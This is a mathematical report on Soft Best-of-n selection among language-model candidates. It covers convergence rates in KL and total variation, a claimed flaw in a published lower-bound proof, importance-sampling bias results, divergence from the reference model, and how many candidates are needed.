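TV(P*, P_n) ≤ E_{P*}[ max(W − 1, 0) ] / n ≤ (1 + V)/n

In the two-answer example with ten candidates, the middle expression is 0.038 and the actual distance is 0.020.

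Agapiou and colleagues had already proved a similar bound for importance sampling in general, also assuming only that V is finite. They show that, for any function with values between −1 and 1, the expected importance-sampling estimate differs from the function's average under the target by at most 12(1 + V)/n. For Soft Best-of-n, the expected estimate is the function's average under P_n. The largest difference between these two averages, over all such functions, is twice the total variation distance between P_n and the target, so their result bounds this distance by 6(1 + V)/n.

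Their paper also shows that an average computed from one set of weighted candidates has a mean squared error of at most 4(1 + V)/n, so its typical error is of order 1/√n. That error includes the random variation from drawing a particular set. P_n averages over all possible sets, which cancels most of this variation.

Some guarantees cover other cases at the slower 1/√n rate. Verdun and colleagues combine their KL theorem with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to bound the shortfall at this rate for unbounded rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Geuter and colleagues state a guarantee at the same rate on the true reward, for a variant that draws candidates from a smaller model and selects among them using an approximate reward.

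### What the direction of the divergence controls

The theorem bounds KL(P* ‖ P_n), which averages the log ratio under the target. This direction heavily penalises an output distribution that seldom produces answers the target favours, so a small value means that Soft Best-of-n covers the target well. The first Jensen step also gives a lower bound on the probability of each answer. With 100 candidates, an answer whose density ratio is 10 has at least 100/109, or about 92%, of its target probability.

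The same direction, KL(P* ‖ P_n), is much less sensitive to answers that the method returns too often. Suppose that good answers have reward 1 and a total probability of 0.045 under P, and that all other answers have reward 0. At λ = 0.05, the target gives the bad answers a total probability of about 4 × 10^(−8). But 1% of the time, a set of 100 candidates contains no good answer, and the method must return a bad one. Soft Best-of-n therefore produces bad answers more than 200,000 times as often as the target does, yet KL(P* ‖ P_n) is only 0.010 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(P_n ‖ P*), is 0.114 nats.

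A small KL(P* ‖ P_n) does limit the absolute size of such errors. If the target gives a set of answers almost no probability, a divergence of 0.01 nats allows P_n to give them up to about 1%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those answers can do.

The reverse divergence, multiplied by λ, is how far the output distribution's KL-regularised objective falls below its maximum. In this example, that is 0.05 × 0.114, or about 0.006. Theorem 1 does not bound the reverse divergence, because its proof uses a lower bound on P_n(x) and the reverse divergence requires an upper one. That upper bound depends on how often the total weight of the candidates is unusually small.

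### Best-of-n and the best trade-off

The optimisation problem also gives a standard for comparing selection methods. For each λ, the tilted target has the highest expected reward of any distribution whose KL divergence from P is no larger. Plotting the target's expected reward against its divergence for every λ produces a curve that no method can exceed. Verdun and colleagues plot this curve for a source with three symbols, and Best-of-n falls below it.

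This can happen only when there are at least three answers. With two answers, every distribution that favours the better one is the tilted target for some λ, so Best-of-n always lies on the curve. With three, a distribution can have the same expected reward as a tilted target but divide its probability among the answers less efficiently.

For example, let three answers have equal probability under P and rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. The table compares Best-of-n at n = 4 with the tilted target that has the same expected reward, which is the one at λ = 0.123:

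| Distribution | Reward 0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 1 | Expected reward | KL from P (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, n = 4 | 0.012 | 0.185 | 0.802 | 0.969 | 0.555 |
| Tilted target | 0.0002 | 0.307 | 0.693 | 0.969 | 0.480 |

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. It shifts a lot of probability from the second-best answer to the best one for a reward gain of only 0.1, yet it still returns the worst answer 1.2% of the time. The tilted target accounts for the size of each reward gap and achieves the same expected reward with less divergence.

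## Whether the 1/n rate is the true rate

For a fixed target and a bounded reward, the KL divergence falls like 1/n², so ten times as many candidates reduce it about a hundredfold. Verdun and colleagues claim that no bound on the divergence can improve on the rate 1/n in general. That rate is correct for the divergence in the worst case, when the target may change with n, and also for the total variation distance and the loss of expected reward.

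The objections below, and any calculations without a cited source, are original to this report. The objections are based on checking the proofs in the May 2025 version of the paper and are not published corrections. A later version may differ.

### The two arguments for 1/n

Theorem 2 of the paper is a lower bound on the total variation distance:

TV(P*, P_n) ≥ C′/√(n − 1)

The constant C′ depends on λ, the reward function, and the second and third moments of e^(r/λ), but not on n. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence would then be at least of order 1/n.

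The other argument is an example with two answers. One has reward 1 and probability p under the reference model, and the other has reward 0. For this case Verdun and colleagues calculate

KL(P* ‖ P_n) = (1/n) · p(1 − p)(e^(1/λ) − 1)² / (p e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)²

The right-hand side is V/n, so the divergence would match the upper bound of Theorem 1 to leading order. The main text gives the formula as an exact equality, which contradicts Theorem 1, because the theorem's upper bound, log(1 + V/n), is smaller than V/n. The appendix gives the formula only up to an error of order 1/n².

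### Why Theorem 2 cannot hold

The proof of Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the total variation distance, E_{P*}[max(W − 1, 0)]/n. For large n, this bound is smaller than C′/√(n − 1) for any positive C′. In the running two-answer example, where W(a) = 1.5 and W(b) = 0.5, the upper bound is 0.375/n. For Theorem 2 to hold, C′ would have to be at most 0.00375 at n = 10,000 and at most 0.000375 at n = 1,000,000, and only C′ = 0 works for every n.

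Work on importance sampling leads to the same conclusion. The bias bound of Agapiou and colleagues limits the total variation distance to 6(1 + V)/n. Laitinen and Vihola (2025), in *Iterated Sampling Importance Resampling with Adaptive Number of Proposals*, study a procedure that keeps its current answer as one candidate, draws n − 1 new ones and selects among all n in proportion to W. They quote a result that such a step returns each answer with probability at least (n − 1)/(2w + n − 1) times its target probability, where w is the largest density ratio. If the current answer is a draw from the reference model, the step is Soft Best-of-n, so the total variation distance is at most 2w/(2w + n − 1), which also falls like 1/n.

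The error is in Appendix E of the paper, in the attempted proof that the correction factor F(x) = P_n(x)/P*(x) is at most about 1 − C′/√(n − 1) for every answer x. This is impossible because F has mean 1 under the target, so it cannot be below 1 everywhere.

Two steps of the proof fail. The upper bound on F(x) contains the term

1/(1 − δ + c), with c = W(x)/(n − 1)

where δ is a small number that the proof sets to 4C′/√(n − 1). For large n, c is much smaller than δ, so the term is greater than 1. Verdun and colleagues nevertheless replace it with 1 − δ/2, which is less than 1. With C′ = 0.1, W(x) = 1.5 and n = 10,001, for example, the term is 1.0039 and its replacement is 0.998. With the correct value, the upper bound on F(x) lies above 1 and does not separate P_n from P*.

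The proof also drops a term containing exp(−δ²(n − 1)/(2σ²)), where σ² is the variance of W, because it supposedly decays very fast with n. But the chosen δ makes the exponent −8C′²/σ², which does not depend on n, so the term does not decay.

### The missing probability in the two-answer example

Appendix D expands the average of 1/(e^(1/λ) + S) around the mean of S, where S is the sum of e^(r/λ) over the other n − 1 candidates. The variance of S contributes a term of order 1/n², which becomes order 1/n when the formula for P_n multiplies the average by n. The appendix drops this term as part of an error of order 1/n².

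That leaves the lower bounds on P_n from the first use of Jensen's inequality, which add up to less than 1. In the running example (p = 1/2 and e^(1/λ) = 3), they are 0.714 for a and 0.263 for b at n = 10, a total of 0.977. Putting them into the formula for the KL divergence gives 0.0238 nats, close to the claimed V/n = 0.025. Of this, 0.0228 nats is −log 0.977, which is there only because the bounds do not add up to 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 reduces the divergence to 0.00095 nats, compared with the exact value of 0.00105.

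Theorem 1, its corollary on the lowest temperature and the reward bound in Theorem 3 do not depend on these arguments and remain valid. The paper also cites its lower bound to support the claim that the number of candidates required for selection among whole blocks of text cannot be reduced in general, so that claim needs another justification.

### The correct expansion

Write the denominator in the exact formula for P_n as

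W(x) + W_2 + … + W_n = n + D

The deviation D has mean W(x) − 1, and its mean square is (n − 1)V + (W(x) − 1)². Expanding the fraction gives

n/(n + D) = 1 − D/n + D²/n² − …

On average, the second term contributes −(W(x) − 1)/n and the third contributes V/n plus something of order 1/n². If the reward is bounded, W lies between two positive numbers and all the later terms together are of order 1/n². Therefore

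P_n(x)/P*(x) = 1 + (1 + V − W(x))/n + O(1/n²)

Soft Best-of-n thus returns an answer too rarely when the answer's density ratio is above 1 + V, the average of W under the target, and too often when it is below. Appendix D leaves out the V term. Including it makes the errors cancel, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Now let ε(x) be the relative error P_n(x)/P*(x) − 1. The KL divergence is

KL(P* ‖ P_n) = −E_{P*}[log(1 + ε)] = −E_{P*}[ε] + ½ E_{P*}[ε²] − …

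The first term on the right is exactly zero, because both distributions add up to 1. The divergence therefore depends on the square of the relative error, and since that error is of order 1/n,

KL(P* ‖ P_n) ≈ Var_{P*}(W) / (2n²)

In the running example, W has variance 0.1875 under the target, so the approximation is 0.094/n²:

| n | Exact KL (nats) | Approximation | Theorem 1 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
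| 2 | 0.0354 | 0.0234 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.00105 | 0.00094 | 0.0247 |
| 100 | 9.5 × 10^(−6) | 9.4 × 10^(−6) | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 × 10^(−8) | 9.4 × 10^(−8) | 0.00025 |

The bound is about 23 times too large at n = 10 and more than 2,600 times too large at n = 1,000.

The difference affects the choice of n in practice. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 at λ = 0.1, Theorem 1 requires about 400 candidates to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01 nats. The approximation for that case, 4.2/n², suggests that a few dozen are enough, but it is not a guarantee at such small n.

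The reverse divergence KL(P_n ‖ P*) has the same leading term, because the two directions differ only at third order and higher in the relative error. In the example at n = 10, it is 0.00107 nats. For a bounded reward, the output distribution therefore falls short of the maximum KL-regularised objective by about λ Var_{P*}(W)/(2n²).

### What does fall like 1/n

The total variation distance and the expected reward depend on the relative error itself, not its square. The expansion gives

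TV(P*, P_n) ≈ E_{P*}|W − 1 − V| / (2n)

E_{P*}[r] − E_{P_n}[r] ≈ Cov_{P*}(W, r) / n

where Cov is the covariance. W rises with r, so the covariance is positive unless all rewards are equal. The 1/n rate in Theorem 3 is therefore the true rate for the expected reward. In the running example, both formulas give 0.1875/n, or 0.0188 at n = 10, compared with an exact value of 0.0202 for both quantities.

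By Pinsker's inequality, a total variation distance of order 1/n implies a KL divergence of at least order 1/n². The KL divergence therefore cannot converge faster than order 1/n² for a fixed, bounded, non-constant reward.

### Earlier results on the bias of importance sampling

Statisticians knew the 1/n terms long before Soft Best-of-n had a name. For any function f, the average error, or bias, of the importance-sampling estimate equals the error that Soft Best-of-n makes in the average of f. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, prove that

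n × bias → −E_P[ (f(X) − E_{P*}[f]) W(X)² ]

The right-hand side equals −Cov_{P*}(W, f). If f is 1 for a single answer x and 0 for all others, this expression becomes P*(x)(1 + V − W(x)), the same first-order error as in the expansion above. For bounded functions, the theorem assumes slightly more than a finite V, and also that W is not too close to zero too often. Deligiannidis and colleagues conclude that the total variation distance between one resampled draw and the target is of order 1/n.

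The bias formula has been traced to Hesterberg (1988), who obtained it from an approximation that did not establish that the actual bias was finite. *Improved Sampling-Importance Resampling and Reduced Bias Importance Sampling* (Skare, Bølviken and Holden, 2003) contains a theorem on the relative error ε(x) in the density of a single resampled draw. The upper bound from Agapiou and colleagues cannot show that 1/n is the exact order.

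The result of Deligiannidis and colleagues also covers unbounded functions, including the reward itself. When rewards have normal tails, Verdun and colleagues guarantee only that the shortfall in expected reward falls at least as fast as 1/√n. If rewards under the reference model are normal with variance 1, the limit above gives a shortfall of about e^(1/λ²)/(λn), which is 2.7/n at λ = 1. The 1/√n guarantee is therefore not sharp either.

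The rate 1/√n does apply to a related quantity, the total variation distance between the distributions of two sets of n candidates. In the first set, every candidate is drawn from the reference model. In the second, one candidate, at a random position, comes from the target instead, and softmax selection from this set returns an exact draw from the target. Deligiannidis and colleagues show that the distance is of order 1/√n, and for large n their calculation gives about √(V/(2πn)).

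In the running example with n = 1,000, that distance is 0.0063, while the distance between the distributions of the selected answers is 0.00019. The average weight in a set fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√n. The proof of Theorem 2 relies on the Berry–Esseen theorem, which describes such fluctuations, but they mostly cancel in P_n.

Other ways of selecting among n candidates can converge faster than 1/n in total variation. Skare and colleagues do this by adjusting the selection probabilities. Another option is the independent Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts with the first candidate and goes through the rest in order, switching to the next one with probability min(1, W(next)/W(current)). It returns the candidate it holds at the end. Computing the ratio requires only the two rewards and λ.

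Deligiannidis and colleagues conclude that this algorithm has a smaller bias than resampling under fairly general conditions. In the running example with ten candidates, its total variation distance from the target is 0.25/3⁹, or about 0.000013, compared with 0.020 for Soft Best-of-n. But the advantage may not appear at small n. Skare and colleagues found that Metropolis–Hastings converges faster asymptotically, but their adjusted resampling does better with small samples.

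### When the target changes with n

Theorem 1 covers every target with a given V, whereas the expansion holds for a fixed target as n grows. The expansion therefore does not show that the theorem's rate can be improved uniformly over those targets. For any given n, one can choose a target for which V/n is the right order.

Suppose one excellent answer has probability V/n² under the reference model and a density ratio of n, while all other answers have density ratios close to 1. The excellent answer's target probability is then V/n. It appears among the n candidates with probability about n × V/n² = V/n. When it does, its weight is about equal to the total weight of the other candidates, so Soft Best-of-n selects it about half the time. The overall probability of returning it is therefore about V/(2n), half its target probability.

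The excellent answer contributes (V/n) log 2 to the KL divergence. The other answers, which the method returns slightly too often, reduce the divergence by V/(2n). The total is

KL(P* ‖ P_n) ≈ (log 2 − ½) V/n ≈ 0.19 V/n

A density ratio of about 2.2n, with V unchanged, raises the constant to 0.216. Any bound of the form cV/n that holds for all targets therefore needs c to be at least 0.216, and Theorem 1 proves such a bound with c = 1. In the worst case, then, the theorem's 1/n rate is correct and its constant is at most about five times too large.

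With n = 100 and V close to 1, the excellent answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference model. The divergence is 0.0019 nats and the bound is 0.0098. If n then rises to 10,000 while the target stays the same, the 1/n² formula applies. The divergence falls by a factor of roughly 4,000, to about 5 × 10^(−7), while the bound falls only by a factor of 100.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a density ratio near n requires a temperature λ of about 1/log n or lower. The minimum temperature in the corollary to Theorem 1 decreases at a similar rate. Someone who lowers λ as n grows may therefore stay in the range where 1/n is the right order, if good answers to the prompt are rare enough.

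### Unbounded rewards

A single fixed target can also have a rate between 1/n and 1/n². The 1/n² formula contains the variance of W under the target, which is finite only if W³ has a finite mean under the reference model. A finite V guarantees only that W² has a finite mean, so this variance can be infinite.

Consider again rewards that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 under the reference model. The target is then also exponential but has a heavier tail, as in an example that Deligiannidis and colleagues use. Under the target, the probability that W exceeds n is proportional to n^(−(λ−1)). Soft Best-of-n returns these answers at most about half as often as it should, so they contribute an amount of order n^(−(λ−1)) to the KL divergence. For λ below 3, this is larger than 1/n². Leaving out the boundary cases, which add a logarithmic factor, the rates are:

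| λ | V | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Finite | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Between 2 and 3 | Finite | 1/n | 1/n^(λ−1) |
| Between 1 and 2 | Infinite | 1/n^(λ−1) | 1/n^(λ−1) |

At λ = 2.5, the KL divergence is about 0.73/n^1.5 for large n. With 10,000 candidates that is 7 × 10^(−7) nats, whereas Theorem 1, with V = 0.8, gives 8 × 10^(−5).

At λ = 1.5, the total variation distance falls like 1/√n, the rate in Theorem 2, but the theorem doesn't apply because it assumes finite second and third moments and V is infinite. Deligiannidis and colleagues also show that if W has a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2, the typical error of an average from one weighted set is at most of order n^(−(p−1)/p). At λ = 1.5, p can be any number below 1.5, so this bound is of order n^(−r) for any r below 1/3. The distribution of the selected answer converges faster than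 this bound.

A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many answers, so its density ratios have a maximum and the 1/n² rate eventually applies. But this rate applies only when n is well above the density ratios of the answers that account for most of the variance of W under the target. With fewer candidates, the divergence can fall more slowly, as it does with an unbounded reward.

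## How far the selected answers move from the reference model

The divergence KL(P_n ‖ P) measures how much selection changes the reference model's behaviour. It is distinct from the divergence from the reward-tilted distribution, which measures how closely Soft Best-of-n approximates its target. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) treat a small shift from the reference model as a sign that selection has largely preserved the model's capabilities.

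The size of the shift also limits how much selection can raise the expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the rise is at most R√(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality. In the two-answer example (rewards 1 and 0, equal probabilities, e^(1/λ) = 3), the target shifts by 0.131 nats, so the expected reward can rise by at most 0.256. It actually rises by 0.25. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a similar square-root limit for unbounded rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

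### The Best-of-n formula

For several years, papers on Best-of-n gave its KL divergence from the reference model as

log n − (n − 1)/n

Stiennon and colleagues used this expression in 2020, and many later papers did the same. Beirami's group showed that it is only an upper bound, using the same two equally likely answers as the running example:

| n | Formula (nats) | Exact KL with two equally likely answers |
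|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 |
| 256 | 4.549 | 0.693 |

Always returning the better answer gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats, from the reference model. This is the maximum for any number of candidates, although the formula's value grows without limit as candidates are added.

To see where the formula comes from, arrange the answers in order of reward along the interval from 0 to 1, and give each one a stretch as long as its probability. A uniformly random point then falls on answer x with probability P(x), and Best-of-n amounts to drawing n points and keeping the largest. The largest point u has density n u^(n−1), and the mean of log u is −1/n, so its KL divergence from a uniform point is

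log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can tell from the returned answer only which stretch the point fell on. By the data processing inequality, discarding information can't increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the answers is at most the divergence between the points.

Beirami and colleagues prove the bound for a finite set of answers with distinct rewards. Mroueh proves it using the data processing inequality and exponential rather than uniform random variables, and also covers tied rewards and infinite sets of answers. The bound is exact if each answer has a distinct reward and the reward's distribution function under P is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a length limit can't meet that condition exactly because it has only finitely many possible answers.

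Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from P are identical. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error is at most 0.0005 nats at n = 16 and 0.13 at n = 256. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers and moderate n. It fails when the best answer has a substantial probability p, because the true divergence then levels off at log(1/p) as n grows, and the error grows roughly like log(np).

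For such cases they propose an estimator that needs only the probability ε = P(y) of the returned answer y:

(1 − ε)^n · [ log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + (1 − (1 − ε)^n) · log( (1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε )

With two equally likely answers and n = 4, the estimator gives 0.499 nats, while the exact divergence is 0.459. The paper conjectures that the estimator's average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials agreed with this, but the paper has no proof.

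### A bound from the range of the reward

Aminian and colleagues bound the shift for Soft Best-of-n when all rewards lie between 0 and R:

KL(P_n ‖ P) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−R/λ)) )

The proof uses the exact formula for P_n. Dividing by P(x) gives

P_n(x)/P(x) = n · E[ 1 / (1 + Σ e^((r(X_j) − r(x))/λ)) ]

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 candidates. No reward difference is below −R, so the sum is at least (n − 1)e^(−R/λ). This limits the ratio for every answer and therefore its average logarithm.

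As λ approaches infinity, the bound correctly goes to zero. As λ approaches zero, it tends to log n, which exceeds the Best-of-n formula by almost 1 nat when n is large. The version of the method with Gumbel noise removes this excess. It applies Best-of-n to pairs of an answer and a noise value, and the noisy score has a continuous distribution. The selected pair therefore has a divergence of exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, and dropping the noise value cannot increase it, so the Best-of-n formula is also an upper bound for Soft Best-of-n at every temperature.

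As n grows with λ fixed, the bound of Aminian and colleagues tends to R/λ. This limit describes an extreme case in which the returned answer has the highest possible reward and all the other candidates score 0. The bound does not depend on how often the model produces good answers. If high rewards are common, the other candidates also have large weights, so selection changes the distribution little. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 at λ = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, while the target's actual shift from the reference model is 1.30 nats.

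### The target's shift as a ceiling

Phan and colleagues replace the range of the reward with two quantities that depend on its distribution. Let q_1, …, q_n be the selection probabilities for one set of candidates, and define

D = log n − H(q), where H(q) = −Σ q_i log q_i

H(q) is the entropy of the selection probabilities. D is zero when they are all equal and log n when one candidate is certain to be selected. If the target has a finite divergence from P, then for every n

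KL(P_n ‖ P) ≤ KL(P* ‖ P)

KL(P_n ‖ P) ≤ E[D] < KL(P* ‖ P) + log 2

Neither result requires a bounded reward or a finite V. In the two-answer example, the quantities are:

| n | Exact shift (nats) | E[D] | Reward-range bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.122 | 0.916 |
| 100 | 0.129 | 0.130 | 1.079 |
| Limit | 0.131 | 0.131 | 1.099 |

For bounded rewards, E[D] is never larger than the reward-range bound, because that bound also holds for D in every single set of candidates.

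The ceiling KL(P* ‖ P) depends on λ and not on n, so one can keep the shift below a given number of nats for any n by choosing λ so that the ceiling is below that number. With Best-of-n, the only way to limit the shift is to limit n. Phan and colleagues also show that lowering λ never lowers the ceiling. The ceiling's exact value depends on Z, so in practice it has to be estimated.

### Why the three inequalities hold

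The ceiling follows from a contraction argument. The ratio P_n(x)/P(x) is a function h of the density ratio W(x). As W rises, h(W) rises but h(W)/W falls. Both W and h(W) have mean 1 under P, so h(W) cannot always be above W or always below it, and must equal W at some value c. For any other W, h(W) lies between W and c. With ten candidates in the running example, the density ratios of 1.5 and 0.5 become 1.46 and 0.54.

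The KL divergence from P is never larger for P_n than for the target. It is the average under P of the convex function t log t, evaluated at h(W) for P_n and at W for the target. Subtracting the function's tangent line at c leaves a remainder that is smallest at c and grows on both sides, so the remainder is never larger at h(W) than at W. The tangent line has the same average in both cases because h(W) and W have equal means, so the inequality also holds for the average of t log t. The same argument works for other convex functions, so the chi-square divergence of P_n from P is never larger than V.

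We can prove that E[D] is an upper bound by comparing two ways of selecting from the same candidates, with softmax probabilities and uniformly. The KL divergence between the two joint distributions of candidates and selected index is E[D]. If we keep only the selected answer, its distribution is P_n under the softmax rule and P under the uniform rule. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between P_n and P is at most E[D].

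The log 2 result takes more work. Consider the distribution of all n candidates given that the first one is selected. Its divergence from n independent draws is again E[D], and the chain rule splits this into two parts:

- The first candidate, given the others, has a density ratio proportional to W/(W + t), where t is the total of the other density ratios. The contraction argument applies again, so this part is at most KL(P* ‖ P).
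- The other n − 1 candidates are no longer distributed as independent draws, because they lost the selection. If B is the factor by which this changes the probability of a particular set of them, Jensen's inequality limits the divergence to log E[B²]. A symmetry argument with one extra candidate shows that E[B²] is at most 2n/(n + 1), which is below 2.

The excess over the ceiling is therefore at most log(2n/(n + 1)), or 0.47 nats at n = 4.

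Even this constant seems larger than necessary. Phan and colleagues searched several families of distributions for the largest excess. The largest they found was 0.084 nats with two outcomes and about 0.142 nats overall. The overall maximum occurred at n = 320, with a reference distribution that gave only 1% of its probability to the region the target favours. A search over one million random pairs of distributions on 256 outcomes found nothing substantially larger. They suggest that the best constant may be near 0.15, but this is unproven.

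### Estimating the shift from below

An upper bound alone can't show how much of the estimate is slack, so Phan and colleagues also construct a lower one. For an answer Y that Soft Best-of-n has returned, draw M fresh sets of n − 1 candidates from P. Let S_m be the sum of e^(r/λ) over set m, and compute

θ(Y) = (n/M) · Σ_m e^(r(Y)/λ) / ( e^(r(Y)/λ) + S_m )

The mean of θ(Y) over the fresh sets equals P_n(Y)/P(Y). Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log θ(Y) is at most KL(P_n ‖ P). The practical estimate averages log θ over B returned answers and replaces a negative result with zero. It converges to KL(P_n ‖ P) as first M and then B go to infinity.

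This estimate uses many more candidates, since each returned answer requires n for the original selection and M(n − 1) for the fresh sets. Phan and colleagues compared the two estimates using the same total number of candidates on a grid of 1,000 points, with a single-peaked reference distribution and a two-peaked target. At n = 64, the true shift was 1.895 nats, E[D] was 1.969 and the ceiling was 1.994. The lower estimate varied much more between repetitions than the average of D. In most settings it did best with M = 1, which uses the candidates for more returned answers instead of more fresh sets for each.

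### What the experiments found

Another experiment used eight possible outcomes, few enough to calculate P_n exactly. Phan and colleagues kept the reference distribution fixed and tried four reward functions with values between 0 and 1, ranging from one that was highest for the most probable outcomes to one that was highest for the rarest. The researchers varied n and λ and estimated E[D] from 50,000 sets of candidates.

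The target's shift from the reference model was relatively small when probable outcomes had high rewards and much larger when rare ones did. E[D] stayed close to the exact shift in all four cases. The reward-range bound depends only on n, λ and R, so it was the same for all four. At the lowest temperature, λ = 1/12, it tends to 12 nats as n grows.

In a separate test with eight outcomes, E[D] reached 0.603 nats at n = 6, above the ceiling of 0.559, and then fell. The exact shift stayed below the ceiling, as the theorem requires.

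Averaging over 50,000 sets for every prompt is impractical, so Phan and colleagues tested how many sets are enough. They placed normal distributions on 1,000 equally spaced points and moved the target away from the reference until the divergence was 1, 4 or 12 nats. They then averaged D over different numbers of sets and recorded the range that contained the middle 95% of the averages. In the cases they tried, 16 sets were enough for a reliable upper bound, and averages over 64 sets were very close to E[D]. Results were similar for 16 other pairs of distributions, including some with heavy tails or several peaks.

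The spread of D was widest at a divergence of 4 nats and narrower at 12. D can vary only between zero and a fixed maximum, so its variance must be small when its mean is close to either end. A narrow spread is therefore weak evidence that n is large enough. All of these experiments used synthetic distributions rather than a language model.

### Weight entropy and effective sample size

D and the effective sample size, 1/Σ q_i², both summarise how unequal the selection probabilities are. To make them easier to compare, the entropy can be converted into a number of candidates, e^(H(q)), which also runs from 1 to n. For the four candidates with rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, e^(H(q)) is 3.4 at λ = 0.5 and 1.5 at λ = 0.1, while the effective sample size is 3.1 and 1.3. The effective sample size never exceeds e^(H(q)), because squaring gives more weight to the largest probabilities.

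The effective sample size and the entropy-based number estimate different divergences. As n grows, D converges to KL(P* ‖ P), the upper limit on the shift. Dividing n by the effective sample size and subtracting 1 gives the squared coefficient of variation of e^(r/λ) among the candidates, which converges to V. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 at λ = 0.1, V is 4, so when n = 100 the effective sample size is about 20, while the entropy-based number is about 27.

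The effective sample size is more useful than D for judging how close P_n is to the target. Subtracting 1/n from its reciprocal gives an estimate of V/n, which appears in the bound on KL(P* ‖ P_n). With an effective sample size of 20 among 100 candidates, the estimate is 0.04, which gives a bound of about 0.039 nats. D is more useful for limiting the change to the model, and its average has a guarantee at every n.

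Computing the average of D at several values of n can also help in choosing n. If the average still rises steeply with n, the candidates do not yet represent the target. A small average at a single n is little evidence that they do, because D can never exceed log n.

### When the good answers were never drawn

Suppose again that good answers have total probability 0.001 under P, so 90.5% of sets of 100 candidates contain none. Let their reward be 1 and all other rewards 0, with λ = 0.1. The target returns a good answer 95.7% of the time, and its shift from the reference model is 6.43 nats. But in a set without a good answer, every candidate is equally likely to be selected, so D is zero and the effective sample size is 100, which are the best possible values of both measures.

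The theorem still holds, because it concerns the average of D over all possible sets. That average is 0.431 nats, and the true shift is 0.342. The entire average comes from the few sets that contain a good answer, where D is around 4.5. An average over 16 sets is exactly zero 20% of the time and below the true shift 54% of the time. With 64 sets, it is still below the true shift about a quarter of the time. The finding that 16 sets are enough therefore does not extend to rewards this rare.

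Merging the sets before computing the diagnostics makes the problem easier to detect. Sixteen sets of 100 contain at least one good answer with probability 80%. If the merged set of 1,600 contains exactly one good answer, that answer's selection probability is 0.93 and the effective sample size is 1.15, which is clear evidence that n is too small. In the other 20% of cases, the merged set contains no good answer, and both diagnostics again take their best possible values.

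## How many candidates are needed

A selection rule can only return an answer that the reference model generated, so a target that favours rare answers needs many candidates. For many targets the number needed is roughly e^KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the reference model. For long answers, this number can be too large to be practical.

### A limit on every selection rule

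A rule that picks one of n independent candidates, however it uses their rewards, can return the answer x only if at least one candidate is x. This happens with probability at most nP(x), so the n-fold limit on Soft Best-of-n applies to every such rule.

The limit matters for answers whose density ratio W is above n, because the target raises their probability more than n-fold. The target gives this set of answers the probability P*(W > n), while a selection rule can give it at most nP(W > n). If Q is the rule's output distribution, then

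TV(P*, Q) ≥ P*(W > n) − n P(W > n)

In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) use this inequality to show how many draws a rule needs from one distribution to imitate a single draw from another.

For Soft Best-of-n, the first Jensen step in the convergence proof gives an upper bound on the same distance. Both bounds are averages under the target:

Any rule: TV ≥ E_{P*}[ max(1 − n/W, 0) ]

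Soft Best-of-n: TV ≤ E_{P*}[ W/(W + n) ]

An answer whose density ratio W is far above n adds nearly all of its target probability to both bounds, while an answer with W far below n adds almost nothing. Soft Best-of-n therefore comes close to the target only if n exceeds W for most answers drawn from the target.

### The threshold near e^KL

The average of log W under the target is KL(P* ‖ P). If log W is usually close to this average, a typical answer from the target has a density ratio W near e^KL, and n must be about that large.

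Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove the corresponding result for importance-sampling estimates in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. About e^KL draws are necessary and sufficient for accuracy, provided fluctuations of log W under the target are small compared with KL. Their second theorem covers estimates that divide the weights by their sum, as Soft Best-of-n does.

For Soft Best-of-n, the two bounds above lead to a simple version. For any t ≥ 0:

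- With n = e^(KL + t) candidates, the total variation distance from the target is at most P*(log W > KL + t/2) + e^(−t/2).
- With n = e^(KL − t) candidates, the distance is at least P*(log W > KL − t/2) − e^(−t/2) for every selection rule.

If log W is concentrated, the first expression is close to 0 and the second is close to 1 once t is well above the fluctuations of log W. The second line uses the same step as the converse proof by Chatterjee and Diaconis. By Markov's inequality, a single candidate has W above e^(KL − t/2) with probability at most e^(−(KL − t/2)), so the probability that at least one of the n candidates exceeds this threshold is at most e^(−t/2).

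### An example with normal rewards

Suppose rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4λ. Rewards under the target are then also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean four standard deviations higher. Under the target, log W has mean 8 and standard deviation 4, so the KL divergence is 8 nats and e^KL is 2,981.

The chi-square divergence V is e^16 − 1, or about 8.9 million. If n must be at least V, the number of candidates needed is therefore about 3,000 times e^KL. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives a criterion of this kind for averages of bounded functions.

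The two bounds on total variation give these values:

| n | Lower bound, any selection rule | Upper bound, Soft Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 2,981 (e^KL) | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
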